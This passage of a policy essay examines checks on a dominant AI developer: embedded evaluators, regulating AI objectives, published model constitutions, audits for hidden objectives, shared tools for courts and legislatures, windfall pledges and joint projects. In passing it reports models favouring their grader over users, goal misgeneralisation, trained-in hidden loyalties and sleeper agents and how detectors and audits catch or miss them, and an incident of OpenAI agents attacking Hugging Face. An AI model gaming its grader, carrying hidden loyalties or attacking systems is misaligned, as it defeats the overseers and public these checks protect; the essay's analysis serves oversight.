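Access of this kind can still produce information that outsiders would not otherwise get. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably explained most of the acceleration. In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling in its speed of progress. METR's estimate relied partly on unreleased Anthropic models, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, the part that would best show whether a leader could pull away from its rivals.

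Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The largest difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners. Even permanent access does not guarantee that examiners will notice a problem. JPMorgan's main supervisor, for example, had about 65 examiners on site at the time of the bank's 2012 losses.

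An AI company that was far ahead could end the arrangement when the contract ran out, but others would at least see it happen. Expelling the evaluators could serve as an alarm, like a cancelled election in Fearon's model, if somebody was still able to act on it. OpenAI had reasons to cooperate in November that a leader beyond the reach of the law would not have. It had just signed the White House accord, and California had sued it over 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

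Amodei now wants a law that requires embedded evaluators. The Decoder reports that in June he also called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Evaluators would then supply information to an agency that could compel the company to act. Zvi supports audits but worries that a company could satisfy a legal requirement only on paper. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California's law and keeps another that it takes more seriously.

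### Regulating an AI's goals

Crane expects governments to eventually control monopolies by regulating the objectives of their AI systems. Without such regulation, a company would tell its system to maximise profit. A regulator could require the system to maximise the total gain to everyone and divide it among shareholders, workers and customers by a fixed formula. EU law already contains a modest version of this idea, since competitors can defend some restrictive agreements by showing that consumers get a fair share of the benefit.

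In the earlier example, a monopolist charges €50 for a product that costs nothing to make, sells 50 units and earns €2,500. Its customers gain €1,250, the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay. If the AI gave the product away, customers would take 100 units and the total gain would rise to €5,000. Under a formula that split this equally, customers would pay the company €2,500 in subscriptions and keep the other €2,500. The company would earn as much as before, and its customers would gain twice as much. The company would also receive half the benefit of any improvement, whereas a utility with a guaranteed profit has little reason to improve anything.

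Customers do not tell the regulator what the product is worth to them, so the AI could overstate the total gain. If it reported €6,000 instead of €5,000, the company would collect €3,000. Crane replies that the AI handles the complicated calculations and the regulator only has to understand what the AI is programmed to do. But he also says that regulators will need AI tools "with comparable intelligence" to those of the firms they regulate. His proposal therefore does not need a rival company, but it does need the state to match the leader in AI, which is hard if nobody else can build systems as good.

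He also assumes that somebody writes the AI's goal down. Developers of today's models write down how they will reward a model during training, but the model may learn a different goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with a simple video game in which they rewarded an AI for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end, although anyone reading the program would have concluded that its goal was the coin.

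The same problem appears in large models. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that as training continued, models could increasingly favour what their grader preferred over what users had asked for or what OpenAI's leaders said they wanted. A regulator that approved such a system's written goal would have approved a different goal from the one the system followed.

This objection is weaker against Crane's other suggestion, that regulators should clear a dominant firm's new AI system before the firm deploys it and then monitor what the system does. Regulators could judge the system's behaviour without having to read its goals. But the firm could run the approved system for its customers and a different one in its laboratory, so the clearance would have to cover internal use too.

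### Rules that models follow

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its family of models. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge the legitimacy of an attempt to gain power by whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to elections and courts, and whether the people involved are acting openly. Helping anyone to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it.

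OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose most basic rules take priority over instructions from the businesses and people who use the model. The 2025 version is less specific about seizures of power, but in it OpenAI says it will not let people use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, just as human employees should. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would obey their owners and break the law whenever it served them and they could avoid detection. The law could place duties directly on the agents without treating them as persons with rights. The case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where they would replace officials who have sworn to obey the constitution.

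Models that refuse could restore much of the protection that automation removes, as in the earlier example of the ruler facing ten groups. This check does not depend on a rival company matching the leader's capability, because the model that refuses is the leader's own best system.

The law is a weaker standard when the leader can change it. German officials who followed every valid decree in 1933 would have helped Hitler. A law-following AI would need a rule for cases where a statute violates the constitution and the judges have lost their independence. Anthropic's broader test of legitimacy handles this case better, but it gives the model more discretion, and people who disagree with its judgement cannot vote it out. Both approaches also depend on the AI knowing what its work is for. An AI that translates messages or repairs drones may never learn that it is helping with a coup.

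Anthropic can also rewrite Claude's constitution. The document covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Developers also commonly train versions without the usual refusals to test how dangerous a model could be, and a chief executive who wanted help with a coup could use one of those. If somebody at Anthropic tried to bypass the company's official processes, Claude is supposed to stop helping, but it should not lie, sabotage or resist retraining.

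Anthropic has a good safety reason for that limit, because a model that fought its developers whenever it thought them illegitimate would be dangerous if it were mistaken. But it means the model can only delay an executive with enough time and engineers to retrain it. Somebody else has to control the retraining to prevent that. Forethought therefore wants the AI systems that do AI research to refuse to insert hidden loyalties into their successors, so that an executive could not simply order them to do it. A law could also require a company to publish any change to the rules some months before training a model on it. The leader would then have to break the law while others still had time to respond.

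### Searching for hidden objectives

Published rules are useful only if somebody can check that a model follows them. In the experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of the teams that looked for a model's hidden objective found it, but the teams knew that something was wrong with the model, which real auditors might not know.

AI auditors were less successful in tests that Anthropic published in July 2025. An AI agent investigating the same model found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the results of many parallel attempts raised this to 42%. Such an auditor is cheap enough to run on every new model. A hidden loyalty passing through five generations of AI would face five audits, and if each had an independent 42% chance of finding it, at least one would succeed about 93% of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, because a loyalty that escaped one audit would probably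 escape another of the same kind.

Looking at the model's internal activity can work much better. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a simple detector on the sleeper agents that Hubinger's team had trained to insert security flaws. Given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, the detector correctly identified the first more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that the signal might be so clear because the behaviour had been deliberately trained in. A secret loyalty would also be trained in deliberately, but whoever did so could test it against the same detector first.

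All these results come from models that the auditors could open and study. An audit gives little protection if the leader decides which models the auditors see. It also matters who trained the AI that does the auditing, because a disloyal system might overlook disloyalty in another.

### The same tools for the checkers

A legislature can question a powerful executive better if it has its own experts. Until 1974 the US Congress relied heavily on the president's staff for budget figures. It created the Congressional Budget Office that year, after President Nixon refused to spend money Congress had voted. Since 1975 the British state has helped fund research by opposition parties in Parliament. In both cases the government kept far more staff than its critics, but the critics had enough to catch its mistakes and test its claims.

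A modern equivalent would give courts, legislatures, auditors and opposition parties access to the best AI models. Forethought recommends that developers share their capabilities with several independent bodies so that a small group cannot keep them to itself. The recipients need to read what the leader produces, look for errors and warn other people. This differs from compulsory licensing because they do not have to compete with the leader or build the next model.

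A leader could comply formally and withhold most of the benefit. It could offer last month's model, which would be about 84% as capable as the newest one if capability doubled every four months, but only half as capable if it doubled every month. It could also offer the newest model with too little computing power, or without the internal tools that make it useful. Or it could record every question and so learn what a judge or an opposition party was investigating. Running the model on computers that the court or legislature controls would solve the last problem, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the model from.

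Good tools do not make up for a lack of time and people. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A parliamentary committee with a few staff would face the same difficulty and have less practice at spotting the agents' mistakes.

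Whoever funds the tools can also withdraw them. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, and a new majority closed it in 1995 by cutting its funding. An opposition party would need more secure access to its tools, because the government would decide whether to renew that access. If a contract ran past the next election and the money was already set aside, a government that wanted to end the access would at least have to break the contract openly.

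### Promises made before the lead exists

Companies that do not know who will win may all agree to limits on the winner. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes such an agreement, in which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. In one illustrative schedule, the company would give 1% of the part of its annual profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion and the company made $2 trillion, it would owe $209 billion, with $9 billion from the first band and $200 billion from the second.

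The promise costs little to make. A company that thought it had a 1% chance of making such a profit in some future year would be giving up about $2 billion on average, and would get the goodwill at once. When the profit arrived, breaking the promise would save it $209 billion. If a court could make it pay the debt plus a 50% penalty, $313.5 billion in all, the company would do better to keep the promise only if the court had more than a two-thirds chance of succeeding. As the company's power grew, that chance might fall below two thirds, and the company would then do better on average by breaking the promise.

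Such promises can fail well before a company becomes too powerful for the courts to restrain. When OpenAI first took investors' money on a large scale in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that to go to the charity that controlled it. The reorganisation of October 2025 replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The charity received a 26% stake and the right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. The new terms may turn out to be good for the charity, but the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars when it negotiated them. The attorneys general who reviewed the plan accepted the change.

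The pledge in OpenAI's charter to assist a rival project is even harder to enforce. OpenAI suggested the pledge might typically apply when another project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself whether that point had come and whether the other project shared its values. The charter names nobody who could sue. The pledge also would not restrain OpenAI as the leader, because it applies only when OpenAI is behind.

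People who want a promise to last can ask for part of what was promised up front. A charity that already owns a fifth of a company's shares does not depend on the company's future generosity, although it still needs courts to protect its property. A promise is also more likely to last if the leader will keep needing the people to whom it made the promise. English kings' main reason to repay old loans was that they would want new ones. An AI company that needed foreign chips every year would have a similar reason to keep its promises to the countries that made the chips, until it could make its own.

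### One project or several

Some people prefer a single project under public control to preserving competition. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI, while its members banned such work everywhere else. The project could stop to fix a safety problem without worrying that a competitor would overtake it. Governments would also have only one set of laboratories to inspect and protect from theft.

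Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a narrower version, in which the United States and its allies merge their efforts, and concludes that it would probably be a mistake. Merging would end the race among Western companies, but it might intensify the race with China, which would see a government project as a threat and respond. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project could be better protected but would attract stronger attacks. Forethought's deciding concern was the concentration of power. When there are several projects, they can expose one another's misconduct, and customers, governments and employees can go elsewhere.

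The disagreement depends largely on how often other projects could stop a seizure of power. Suppose the head of each project has a 2% chance of attempting one, and that an attempt always succeeds if there is only one project. With three projects, the chance of at least one attempt is about 6%, so three are safer than one only if the other projects would stop more than about two thirds of attempts. Rivals a few months behind might stop that many, since they could test the leader's systems and recognise what it was doing. Rivals years behind would add hardly any protection, even though their heads might also attempt to seize power.

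A joint project would have no equal, so its members would need to build limits into it at the start. Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, is an encouraging precedent. When it began in 1964, the United States had the rockets and most of the technology, and held about 61% of the votes. But important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5%, so the United States could block them but not make them alone. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40% of the votes. The United States accepted these limits largely because a worldwide telephone system needed other countries' ground stations and customers.

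An AI project might need its partners less. If all the data centres were in one country, its government could ignore a vote by the members and send in soldiers. The members could reduce that danger by dividing the chips and the keys to the model among several countries, each of which could switch off its own share of the chips. This would make training slower and more expensive. Members would also want to keep their own engineers and chips outside the project, so that they could leave and start again.

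The project would also need its own version of the other limits. Evaluators whom the director could not dismiss would need access to models during training. The project's AI systems would need rules that the director could not change alone, and the members' legislatures would need access to the same models as the project's staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* advises against a centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and advises making any such project coup-proof before it begins. The safeguards should come first because each government has the most bargaining power before it hands over its chips.
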